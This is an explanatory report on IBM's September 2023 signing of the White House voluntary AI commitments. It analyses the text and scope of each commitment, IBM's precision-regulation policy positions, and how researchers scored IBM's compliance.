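# IBM and the White House Voluntary AI Commitments of September 2023

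## What did IBM sign on 12 September 2023?

IBM, the American computing and consulting company, signed the White House voluntary AI commitments on 12 September 2023. These are eight promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI) that technology companies made to President Joe Biden's administration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts sixteen signatories in three rounds: seven in July 2023, eight in September 2023, including IBM, and Apple in July 2024.

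Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed first, on 21 July. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that these seven included most of the firms with the expertise and supercomputers to build the most capable systems of the day. The September signatories were a more varied group of eight companies, made up of Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. A chip designer, a maker of image-editing software and a data-labelling firm had now signed much the same text as the developers of the leading chatbots.

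FedScoop reported that representatives of the eight companies met Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients and other officials. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in its fact sheet. It was drafting an executive order on AI and wanted bipartisan legislation to follow. The Cyprus Mail called the commitments a stopgap because members of Congress had talked about AI laws but had introduced few and passed nothing significant.

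IBM had only recently entered the market that the pledge addressed. IBM (2023) announced watsonx, its platform for building and running AI models, in May, and the rollout began on 11 July, according to AIwire's *IBM Introduces watsonx* (2023). Customers used it to work with foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. IBM's *Building AI for business* (2023) introduced the company's own family of foundation models, Granite, on 7 September, five days before the signing. It described two models of 13 billion parameters each, one for following instructions and one for chat, and pitched them for office work such as summarising, classifying and answering questions about documents. The models became generally available only on 28 September, when IBM (2023) also extended its standard intellectual property protection to them, so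 most customers could not yet use them when IBM signed the pledge.

### The eight commitments

The fact sheet gives each promise a sentence or two and leaves out most of the limits. The limits are in the three-page text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which groups the promises under safety, security and trust. Its verbs vary widely in strength, and because there is no regulator to interpret them, they are the best guide to what a signatory agreed to do.

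Commitment one concerns red-teaming, the practice of testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Here the language is firm. Companies "commit to" both internal and external red-teaming, and to a detailed testing regime that draws on independent experts for every major public release of a new model within scope. They must give significant attention to five areas:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
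- help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, up to the control of physical systems
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

In the September text, the list applies "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualifier that was not in the July text. A company whose model summarises contracts could reasonably spend less effort on the risk of self-replication than OpenAI. The same commitment includes a promise to advance AI safety research, including research on how models arrive at their decisions.

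The second promise is to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. A company could work toward that for years without achieving it. More firmly, signatories "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of warnings about emerging threats but is not required to, so a company that joined a standards body and never passed on a warning would still have kept the firm part of this commitment. The September version also makes any sharing subject to privacy law, regulation and "contractual obligations", words missing from the July text. That exception could be wide for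 a supplier like IBM, whose models run on its clients' data and under its clients' contracts.

The third commitment is to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Signatories agree to "invest in" cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. Specifically, each company agrees to treat the weights as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats and keep the weights in a secure environment. The commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it does not apply to open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download.

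Critics noticed the gap in July. The fact sheets for both rounds describe the companies as agreeing that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre, of the same think tank as Fist, called that line "a gaping hole", since other people can strip the safeguards from a published model. He cited Meta's Llama 2, an uncensored variant of which appeared a day after release. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* also listed open-sourcing among the announcement's notable omissions. By October 2024, when IBM (2024) released Granite 3.0, it was putting the whole family online under a permissive open-source licence, so the security promise covers such models only from training to publication.

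Under commitment four, companies "incent" outsiders to find and report flaws. They can either set up bounties, contests or prizes for systems within scope, or add their AI systems to a bug bounty programme they already run (a standing offer to pay people who report weaknesses). Michael Depp, also at CNAS, thought this was a good idea for models that a company runs on its own servers, because one repair reaches every user. With open models, each user has to apply the fix, and careless reporting may tell attackers where to look.

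Under the fifth promise, companies will "develop and deploy" ways for people to tell that audio or visual material came from an AI, either by provenance data (a record of origin that travels with the file) or by watermarking (a signal in the content itself). The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Companies will also build tools for checking whether material came from their own systems. The promise does not cover text, so it did not apply to the first Granite models, which handled language and code. Caleb Withers of CNAS considered the exclusion of text a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of 2023 mostly produced text.

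Commitment six matters most to anyone trying to check compliance with the others. Signatories "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover safety evaluations, limitations that bear on appropriate use, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Wang and colleagues point out that this is the only commitment under which companies undertook to make such information public. The red-teaming commitment also includes a promise to disclose testing and safety procedures, but in these same reports. A signatory could therefore comply fully with the insider-threat commitment without disclosing anything about its programme.

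In the seventh commitment, companies agree to "prioritize research" on the societal risks of AI, including bias and threats to privacy. The text gives little detail. Companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing risks proactively. Wang and colleagues reasonably ask what would count as satisfactory protection of children, since the phrase could mean blocking abusive images or supervising young users of a chatbot. It is hard to see how a company of IBM's size could break a promise in these terms.

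The last commitment has the most ambitious heading, but its text is weaker. The heading commits companies to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" for society's greatest challenges. In the text, they agree "to support research and development" of such systems, with climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats as examples. They also agree to support education and training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology. A company can support frontier research without building a frontier model, and several of the September signatories did not build one.

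### Which models the pledge covered

The scope clause, a sentence near the top, determines how much of this applied to IBM. It governs only the places where the commitments "mention particular models". Five of the eight commitments, on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports, do this by referring to models or systems within scope. The other three, on information sharing, societal research and society's challenges, do not, so they apply whatever a company builds.

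The text that companies signed in July, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, covers generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and names the models they must surpass as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Fist noted at the time that this excluded any new system no more capable than GPT-4 and seemed to exclude any narrow system without GPT-4's breadth.

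IBM could have signed that version and changed little. Its 13-billion-parameter models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and IBM sold them on efficiency, without suggesting that they surpassed GPT-4. IBM's later *Granite 4 bets big on small models* still contrasts the company's approach with "chasing the trillion-parameter frontier models of rivals". A Granite model might eventually have overtaken the GPT-4 of July 2023 if that month's frontier had remained the bar. But if the bar rose with the frontier, a company with IBM's strategy would never reach it, and the five model-specific promises would never have applied to any of IBM's models.

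The September clause replaced the industry's best model with the signatory's own as the threshold. It covers generative models "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company", so even a small developer had commitments to meet when it surpassed its own best model. "Current" may refer to the day of signing, which would make IBM's best model of 12 September 2023 the permanent threshold, or to the day of each new release, which would raise the threshold every time IBM builds a better model.

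If the bar stays at the day of signing, it depends on which models count. The clause refers to models a company has "produced", whereas the July text referred to "currently released" ones. IBM had clearly produced the two 13-billion-parameter Granite models by 12 September, although they did not go on general sale until sixteen days later. Under that wording, the Granite models set the bar, so IBM had no duty under the commitments to red-team them or report on them. If the clause had counted only models on general sale, they might have been the first ones it covered.

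Any Granite model that improves on those two then comes within scope, and over the years that means nearly all of them. IBM introduced Granite 3.0 in October 2024 as its "most advanced family of AI models to date". The family's leading model had 8 billion parameters, fewer than its 2023 predecessors, so size doesn't show whether one model is "more powerful" than another, and the text gives no other measure. It is harder to tell whether the smaller models released alongside it are in scope, because IBM compared its new releases with rivals' models and not with its own from the year before.

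If the bar moves, the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model is still covered, because it is the strongest model in IBM's most advanced family. The smaller Granite 3.0 models are covered only if they also beat IBM's previous best, and arguably not even then, if the larger model released on the same day already counts as current. In *IBM Granite 4.0*, the 2025 announcement of the next generation, Soule and Bergmann reported that even the smallest of the new models significantly outperformed the earlier Granite 3.3 8B. Assuming that model was IBM's best until then, the whole release clears a moving bar as well as a fixed one.

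The two interpretations give different results for Granite 4.1, which IBM released in 2026 in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. IBM found that the 8-billion-parameter model "consistently matches or outperforms" the previous generation's 32-billion-parameter model. It therefore probably exceeds a moving threshold, though a model that only matches its predecessor is not more powerful than it. The 30-billion-parameter model presumably exceeds the threshold by more. IBM made no such comparison for the 3-billion-parameter model, reporting only that the new models beat Granite 4.0 models of similar size, which is a much easier test. The 3-billion-parameter model would therefore need red-teaming and a public report if the threshold stays at its 2023 level, but probably neither if the threshold moves.

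The same doubt applies to IBM's newest language models, Granite 4.2, which come in the same three sizes. iMagazine's *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2* (2026) covered their release on 26 August 2026. According to IBM's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, the two larger models, but not the smallest, went through an extra stage of training on software engineering and other multi-step tasks. A specialised IBM model for transcription, for example, may be the fastest of its kind and still not be "overall" more powerful than a general language model, so it probably falls outside the commitments on either view.

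The moving bar seems closer to the drafters' intent than the fixed one. The July clause covered models that broke new ground, and the September clause reads like the same idea applied to each company's own models. A bar fixed in 2023 would eventually cover models that run on a laptop and do nothing new. But the "current" model in a dated promise can naturally mean the model of that date, and the White House text is ambiguous. The difference matters little for IBM's strongest models, since each new flagship should clear either bar. Where a test concerned a specific model, Wang and colleagues examined each company's flagship, citing the September wording, and acknowledged that other models might also be in scope.

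Another sentence in the September text loosens the obligations. In it, the signatories recognise that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles" in developing AI, and that each should set its priorities according to what its systems can do. The July text has no similar sentence. IBM had several roles. It trained Granite, advised clients on using AI, and hosted other developers' models on watsonx, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The text never assigns particular duties to particular roles, so in practice each company could work out its own share. One would expect Meta, itself a July signatory, to answer for the red-teaming of Llama 2, and IBM for that of Granite. Wang and colleagues criticise the text for not assigning duties by role, noting that some promises made little sense for some signatories, such as securing weights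 at companies that largely do not develop models.

### How long it lasts, and who checks

The pledge has no end date. Under its duration clause, the companies "intend" to keep their promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". "Intend" expresses a purpose more than an undertaking. The clause does not specify whose regulations would count, or whether a law on one or two of the eight subjects would release a company from all of them. Whether anything has triggered the clause since then depends heavily on how one reads "substantially".

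The administration also set up no way to check whether the signatories kept their promises. Axios noted on 12 September, in *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge*, that the commitments were not legally binding. The text names no monitor and sets no penalty for a breach. It requires companies to publish information about new models, but not to report on their compliance with the pledge as a whole. In July, Fist had asked for mechanisms through which companies could prove that they had met particular commitments, and warned that, especially in security, there is a large difference between doing something on paper and doing it well enough to reduce the risk. Two years later, Wang and colleagues were still recommending a basic version of this, in which each signatory would publish an account of what it had done under each commitment six months after signing.

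## How did IBM explain its decision to sign?

IBM's own explanation for signing is hard to find. The newsroom's *All press releases* list has nothing about the pledge for September 2023, although it does include an unrelated release from the day after the signing. The best guide to the company's reasons is what its executives said about AI policy in the months before and after it signed.

IBM said a good deal, most of it about law. On 28 August, two weeks before the signing, IBM's chairman and chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI needed guardrails but that governments should regulate bad uses rather than pause the whole technology, according to Lokmat Times' *Regulate bad AI use cases, not whole tech* (2023). This was already IBM's position, and it fits poorly with a pledge whose most specific duties depend on how powerful a model is.

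### Precision regulation

IBM argues that the law should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, a position it calls precision regulation. Christina Montgomery, then the company's chief privacy and trust officer, made this argument to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023). She compared AI to a wrench, which people use to assemble desks and to build aircraft. The rules for each product depend on what it is for rather than on the tool used to make it.

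Montgomery asked Congress for four things. First, the strictest rules should apply to the riskiest uses, so a system that supports credit or housing decisions would face stricter rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants. Second, the government should define which uses are high-risk, so that developers know in advance what requirements a product must meet. Third, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Fourth, the law should require companies to conduct impact assessments for higher-risk uses, showing how their systems perform on bias tests and how else they might affect the public.

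She was blunter about generative AI, describing calls to regulate it apart from any application as "a serious error". An IBM article for the World Economic Forum (2023) gave a reason in the same month: lawmakers who regulate the technology itself end up constantly reacting to changes in it. Krishna later made the same point in Jacobino's *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*, asking how useful it would have been to regulate the internet in 1995 by regulating dial-up modems.

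In written answers to senators dated 5 June, Montgomery said IBM wanted federal law to override state laws on similar concerns, and expert agencies rather than private lawsuits to enforce the rules (*Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, 2023). She saw no need for a new liability framework because she thought existing common law could settle most cases. But she opposed giving AI the protection of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

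On 27 September, two weeks after signing the pledge, IBM welcomed Senator Amy Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, according to its policy page. The bill fit IBM's precision regulation approach because it targeted one harmful use of AI.

### Where the pledge fits, and where it does not

The testimony also comes closest to giving a reason for signing. Montgomery told the senators that her focus on legislation did not excuse businesses from responsibility, and that companies should take "meaningful steps" of their own. She argued that every company active in AI should have an executive responsible for AI ethics and an ethics board, as IBM did. Her case was partly commercial, since she said customers "will vote with their wallets" if businesses behave irresponsibly. IBM was about to put Granite on general sale to corporate clients, and a public promise to the White House presumably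 did not hurt its reputation with them.

On this view, IBM did not contradict itself by signing. Precision regulation is a view about what the law should require, and the pledge is not law. A company can oppose a law requiring every developer to red-team its powerful models and still red-team its own. The September text made this easier by allowing for differences in use case and role. Montgomery also considered roles in her written answers, where she asked that rules fall on whichever entity is best equipped to fix a problem.

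IBM also wanted some rules to apply to models regardless of how they were used. In her testimony, Montgomery said the law should require developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. This requirement is close to the pledge's promise of public reports, but it goes further in one respect, because those reports need not cover training data.

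Krishna also supported the requirement in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI that AI companies disclose safety testing to the government, though he worried about giving away proprietary information, according to Gairola (2023), in *IBM CEO Says All AI Regulations, Even President Biden's Latest Executive Order*. IBM was evidently willing to accept mandatory disclosure about models, but it objected much more strongly to needing permission to build them.

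Krishna objected to AI licensing in *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, an essay probably from the autumn of 2023. The essay set out three tenets: regulate risk and not algorithms, hold creators and deployers of AI accountable, and support open innovation instead of licensing. Krishna argued that licensing would raise costs, hurt smaller companies and open-source developers, and entrench a few large firms. He pointed to semiconductors, where governments have regulated when, where and how people use chips without licensing the invention of new ones. The pledge required no licence, so IBM could sign it without giving up this position.

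Other differences between IBM's approach and the pledge are harder to explain away. If a bank used an old, small model to screen loan applicants, IBM's approach would apply its strictest rules, but the pledge's model-specific promises would cover the model only if it had exceeded the power threshold when it was released. If a developer released its most powerful model yet and customers used it only to summarise contracts, the pledge would still call for red-teaming and a public report. *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier IBM paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, suggested that a cursory appraisal would probably be enough for some low-risk uses.

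Deliberate misuse is a more serious problem for IBM's view. Rules about uses work best on companies that deploy AI openly, such as banks and employers, because a regulator can find them and demand an assessment, which someone planning a biological attack would not file. Much of this misuse has to be prevented before release, when the developer can test what the model will help with, and red-teaming under the pledge is most valuable at that stage. In the *Sunday Times* that October, Krishna was quoted calling the misuse of AI for terrorism, bioterrorism and cyberattacks "a good topic to worry about" (Armitage, 2023).

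He worried less about machines escaping human control. He said in Gordon and Murray's *Tech CEOs differ on AI* (2023) that AI would not take over from humanity for at least the next few decades. Montgomery likewise thought that regulators had far more important near-term issues. The pledge's red-teaming list includes both kinds of danger, but the list is qualified by relevance, so IBM could sign without sharing every worry on it.

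The White House also meant the pledge to lead to regulation. If Congress had turned the eight promises into law unchanged, several of them would have regulated powerful models themselves, which is much of what Montgomery had warned against in May. IBM was therefore supporting a temporary arrangement that it would have partly opposed as permanent law.

IBM was also uncomfortable with the biggest AI developers setting the terms. "You can't just have the rules being written by a handful of companies", Montgomery said in Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors* (2023), published eighteen days after the signing. Yet the pledge's first signatories included several of the most powerful companies in the industry. By joining, IBM gained some standing in a process it might otherwise have had no part in. The changes made for the September round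 suited IBM, but they also suited the other new signatories, so they are not evidence that IBM asked for them.

### Liability and openness

Krishna wanted legal liability, rather than licensing of AI models, to keep developers careful. In an October 2023 interview with POLITICO, *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, he argued that developers should be liable for flaws that cause harm and deployers for improper use. An employer that discriminates, for example, should not escape the charge because it used AI. POLITICO contrasted this position with other technology companies' calls for light regulation.

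The proposal was milder than it sounds, since Krishna did not explain how lawmakers should enforce this accountability. Montgomery had already told the Senate that IBM wanted neither a new liability framework nor private lawsuits under new AI rules, and Hagemann and Leclerc had suggested some protection from liability for companies that follow recognised standards. These positions are compatible if "accountable" mainly means that AI companies should get no blanket immunity from existing law. Krishna acknowledged that IBM would face legal risk too, but less than some rivals, because it mostly builds models for businesses that have their own financial reasons to obey the law.

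The other part of IBM's explanation was openness. In *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, published the day Biden signed the order, Krishna praised its attention to how the government buys and uses AI, and added that "the best way to address potential AI safety concerns is through open innovation". He argued that a varied community of developers and academics would advance the science of AI safety faster and keep the market competitive.

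In December 2023, IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other bodies that promotes open AI. It grew from 50 members and collaborators to more than 140 organisations by February 2025, according to IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025). One of the alliance's working groups deals with trust and safety, and Wang and colleagues later gave IBM a point for belonging to the alliance when they scored companies on the commitments. IBM says in the same statement that it considers openness a safety measure because when more people can examine a model, someone is more likely to find its weaknesses and fix them.

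This argument is good on finding flaws but weaker on repairing them, for the reason Depp gave when discussing bug bounties. Also, anyone who wants the unrepaired version of an open model can keep it. IBM did not have to settle the matter to sign, because the pledge's security promise no longer applies once a company publishes the weights.

### From Biden to Trump

President Donald Trump's administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan in early 2025. Montgomery signed IBM's reply, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), on 28 February. It recommends a "permissive regulatory regime", a phrase that would have been out of place in her Senate testimony, where she said that AI could not be "another era of move fast and break things". The letter still mentions protecting consumers but gives more space to American leadership and the costs of regulation.

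Much of IBM's underlying policy is the same as in 2023. IBM still describes AI as a tool and wants the law to regulate its uses according to risk. It also still wants separate obligations for developers and deployers, disclosure when people are dealing with AI, and information about training data. Its request that Congress override state AI laws predates the new administration, as Montgomery had made it in June 2023. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found this request to be a common theme among the submissions.

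IBM's position changed most clearly on impact assessments. In 2023, Montgomery wanted the law to require them for higher-risk uses. In 2025, IBM proposed "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)". This makes precision regulation much weaker, because the required assessment was the part that would have made a company examine a risky system before a regulator or court became involved. Under the remaining disclosure rules, people would learn that they were dealing with AI, but not necessarily how well it had performed on tests for bias.

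IBM also sounded more confident about the risks of open models. It argued that the evidence of danger from open weights was too limited to support conclusions about how to manage it, and that export controls should apply to hardware, not weights. On biological risk, it cited a RAND article that, by IBM's summary, reported that leading models gave attackers nothing they could not find with simple Google searches. The article dates from March 2024, so it is weak evidence about later models. IBM conceded in its submission that new rules for foundation models might be justified "at some point", but said the consequences of getting them wrong were too serious for untested solutions.

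IBM did not withdraw its pledge. It could oppose mandatory audits and still use independent experts to test its models, as it had promised in 2023. It also continued to support liability for AI companies. In April, an IBM official repeated Krishna's three tenets, including the one against immunity for these companies (Daily Tribune, 2025). If IBM's submission helped prevent or delay new rules for models, the company could expect its voluntary promises to remain in effect longer under the pledge's duration clause.

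Krishna's more recent comments accept some government scrutiny of models. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said that national security reviews would serve everybody well if officials decided within a few days or weeks, but not if the process became "a bloated bureaucracy". Such a review examines the model itself, whatever its eventual use, so his conditional support is another departure from regulating uses alone.

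On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described it as a narrowed order that does not compel AI companies to share information about their latest models. Krishna (2026) applauded it the same day in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* and stressed the need to secure open-source software. Axios' *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026) reported that he backed it again at an Axios event the next day. Less than three years earlier, he had supported Biden's order, which required companies to disclose safety tests. Because IBM welcomed both orders, its support is poor evidence of which approach it would choose on its own.

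## How did IBM score when researchers checked?

IBM scored 16 out of 30, or 53.3%, in the first comprehensive check of the pledge. Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, compared what all sixteen signatories had promised with what they had published. IBM came seventh, ahead of every other company that signed in September 2023, but it got no points for three of the eight commitments.

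### How the scoring worked

The White House text includes no test for whether a company has kept a promise, so the researchers wrote their own. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text's wording, with two to seven for each commitment. For each indicator, a company got a point if the researchers found a document of its own that was enough to show it had done what the indicator described, and none otherwise.

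The researchers accepted only material the companies had released, such as research papers, blog posts, usage policies and model cards (short documents on what a model is for and how it performs). They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, and stopped collecting on 31 December 2024. They also ran an automated search through Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the links by hand. They acknowledge that they can't have found everything, since companies take down old pages and others are hard to find on their websites. For indicators about a particular model, they judged IBM on Granite 3.0.

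Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four researchers then settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree about half the time. If IBM was typical, the two initially disagreed on about seven of its 30 indicators, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little.

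### IBM's result

The scores ranged from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple. The mean was 52.3% for all sixteen companies and 42.5% for the September signatories, so IBM was about average overall and well above average for its round. It led that round by only one point, with 16 to Nvidia's 15.

The six companies that scored higher than IBM all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading AI developers share safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six averaged 74.4% and the other companies averaged 39.0%, a difference of more than ten points out of 30. Membership itself earned only two points, for information sharing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pledge better suited the business practices of the companies that signed in July. This is plausible because the White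 House first negotiated the text with companies building the most powerful models.

These figures come from the paper's first version, dated 11 August 2025. Wang and colleagues revised it on 24 September, but IBM's score did not change. In the version published in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference, they put the overall mean at 53.3% and the September signatories' mean at 44.6%, which makes IBM exactly average.

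IBM's results varied widely from one commitment to another:

| Commitment | IBM's points | IBM's score | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Model weight security | 0 of 3 | 0% | 17% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 0 of 2 | 0% | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 86% | 64% |
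| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 50% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |

### Why IBM got three zeros

IBM scored zero for red-teaming even though it did some. Wang and colleagues found that IBM recruited staff volunteers to attack its models and had an outside company red-team Granite. They gave no point for the volunteers because they saw no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, and none for the outside company because IBM had not described how that company worked.

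This looks harsh compared with how the researchers treated two other September signatories. Cohere and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, which several companies joined. Joining a shared event isn't obviously better evidence of a detailed testing regime than commissioning tests of one's own model.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the remaining red-teaming point, which was for covering every risk on the White House's list. IBM's technical report on Granite 3.0 described evaluations in many risk areas, but not a red-teaming programme that covered all the listed risks. This standard was stricter than the one IBM had signed, because the researchers' criteria quote the list but leave out the September commitments' qualifier about relevance.

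IBM scored zero for securing model weights. The researchers noted that it sells related security services to clients, but they found no clear statement that it used such protections when training Granite. They therefore gave it no points for cybersecurity, insider-threat detection or limits on staff access. Ten other companies also scored zero on this commitment, and no company got full marks. Anthropic was the only one to disclose an insider-threat programme.

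The test doesn't suit Granite 3.0 well, because the promise stopped covering the model once IBM published its weights. Someone who stole the weights a month before release would have had them only a month earlier than the public.

That period still matters because a developer may find a dangerous capability in its final tests and decide not to publish, which is useless if someone has already copied the weights. IBM may also have models that it never releases. The promise therefore mattered somewhat for IBM, but much less than for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose businesses depend on keeping their weights secret. A zero on this commitment is weak evidence of how dangerous IBM's practices were.

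IBM's score of zero for third-party reporting is harder to excuse. The researchers found no relevant evidence that IBM offered a bounty for flaws in its models or included the models in an existing bounty programme. The pledge required only one of these, so a company that did what it promised could have scored 50%, as Google did.

Companies can keep their internal security arrangements private, but a bounty works only if some outsiders know about it. Wang and colleagues were surprised by the low scores for bounties because companies that publicise them get more reports. Anthropic disclosed that it had a bounty programme even though the programme was invitation-only. IBM later offered rewards for flaws in Granite through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, but too late to count towards its score.

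Many other AI companies also neglected this. Piao, Li and Woods examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Most of those vendors had made no promise to the White House, though, so the comparison helps explain IBM's zero but does little to excuse it.

An independent reviewer had tested the signatories more directly in February 2024, by looking up their procedures for reporting flaws and sending in trial reports. IBM got 5 points out of 20. Listing a contact email address and answering messages would have been enough for 17. The test also covered ordinary cybersecurity and drew partly on separate British commitments, so the scores don't reflect the White House pledge alone. IBM did badly both in this test and in the one by Wang and colleagues, whereas Nvidia got full marks here but zero from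 Wang and colleagues, who were looking for bounties rather than a working point of contact.

### Where IBM earned its points

IBM's best result was in public reporting, where it got six points out of seven. Only Anthropic got all seven, and IBM finished ahead of OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. The technical report on Granite 3.0 covered the model's capabilities, its societal risks and the results of red-teaming. The model card listed the model's limitations and suitable uses, such as summarising and classifying text, and IBM's cloud service terms set out what customers must not do with its models.

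This result deserves more weight than the others because public reporting is the only commitment that required companies to publish, so a company that published nothing had broken it. IBM missed one point because its safety evaluations included no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

It is less clear whether that omission broke the pledge. Companies agreed to report the safety evaluations they "conducted", including those on dangerous capabilities when disclosure is responsible. If IBM had run no weapons-related tests, it had no results to leave out, and any failure would fall under the red-teaming commitment instead. IBM might also have had good reason to keep the details private if it had run such tests and found something alarming.

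IBM earned both of its information-sharing points through memberships. Every signatory got the first point, which was for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by NIST. The researchers gave IBM the second point, for sharing information with companies, based on its membership in the AI Alliance.

The second of these points does not fit the researchers' own rules. Their criteria require companies to share information that is not already public, with AI safety as the main purpose. For IBM they cite only the alliance's launch announcement and IBM's membership. They refused the same point to Inflection because the group it was involved with, the Partnership on AI, did not appear to involve private sharing between companies. They also refused IBM a point for joining a forum that shares sensitive information on risks, so they presumably did not think the alliance did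 this.

IBM has a better case under the pledge itself. Companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information, and the White House text doesn't require the information to be secret. Founding an organization that has a safety working group could count as working toward it. But the researchers' rule is stricter, and applying it consistently would leave IBM with 15 points, the same as Nvidia.

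IBM did not get the point for sharing information with governments because the researchers found no sustained arrangement for giving officials information about Granite. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Testimony to Congress did not count, so Christina Montgomery's Senate appearance could not have earned IBM the point.

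On societal risks, IBM got points for its safety research and for privacy work that included a free toolkit for developers. It got no point for empowering a trust and safety team, which only Google and Inflection did. IBM sells software for governing AI, but the researchers found no evidence that it had given an internal team the resources and authority to act on risks. They also found nothing relevant on protecting children.

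On the commitment to help address society's challenges, IBM got one point for committing $30 million worth of technology and services to improve water management, and another for a plan to train two million people in AI by 2026. The water point seems generous, since the promise concerned frontier AI systems and the researchers mention none in their explanation. No company earned the third point, for helping citizens understand AI.

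### How much the total means

A quarter of IBM's points were for watermarking. The researchers gave it all four points for that commitment by default, because its flagship models produced neither images nor audio. Excluding watermarking, IBM scored 12 out of 26, or 46%.

However, leaving out watermarking for every company also lowers the overall average to 46%, because most companies scored full marks on it. The default points made IBM's record look better than it was, but not better than other companies' records.

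The researchers gave no such allowance for weight security. Leaving out both commitments gives IBM 12 points out of 23, or 52%, close to its original score. It is reasonable to treat the two differently, since the watermarking promise never applied to Granite 3.0 and the security promise applied until the model's release. Still, IBM's total depends partly on how one scores promises that barely concerned it.

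IBM's score also depends on how much weight each commitment gets. Public reporting has seven indicators and third-party reporting has two, so a simple count of points favours a company that publishes good documentation, even if it offers no bounties. If all eight commitments count equally, IBM still ranks seventh, but its score is 44%, below the average of 48%. IBM stays near the middle of the ranking under all of these adjustments.

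A zero means only that the researchers found too little public proof, which is the scores' most important limit. Wang and colleagues say companies may have kept their promises without publishing evidence. They still think it fair to judge companies by their disclosures, because the pledge was public and the companies claimed to support transparency.

IBM can use this defence for much of what it missed, but not all. It could have run a thorough red-teaming programme, screened for insider threats and briefed officials without publicising any of it. But public education and a bounty programme need people outside the company to know about them. Security is also a weaker excuse for silence than it first appears, since at least one company showed publicly that it met each of the three indicators on model weights.

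The researchers list eight signatories that had published material on their conduct under the pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. IBM is not on the list, and Salesforce is the only company on it from IBM's round. Publishing similar material would have made IBM's claims easier to check, but it would not have guaranteed a good score. The researchers rejected Salesforce's claim to have met the bounty commitment because its existing programme did not specify that it covered AI systems.

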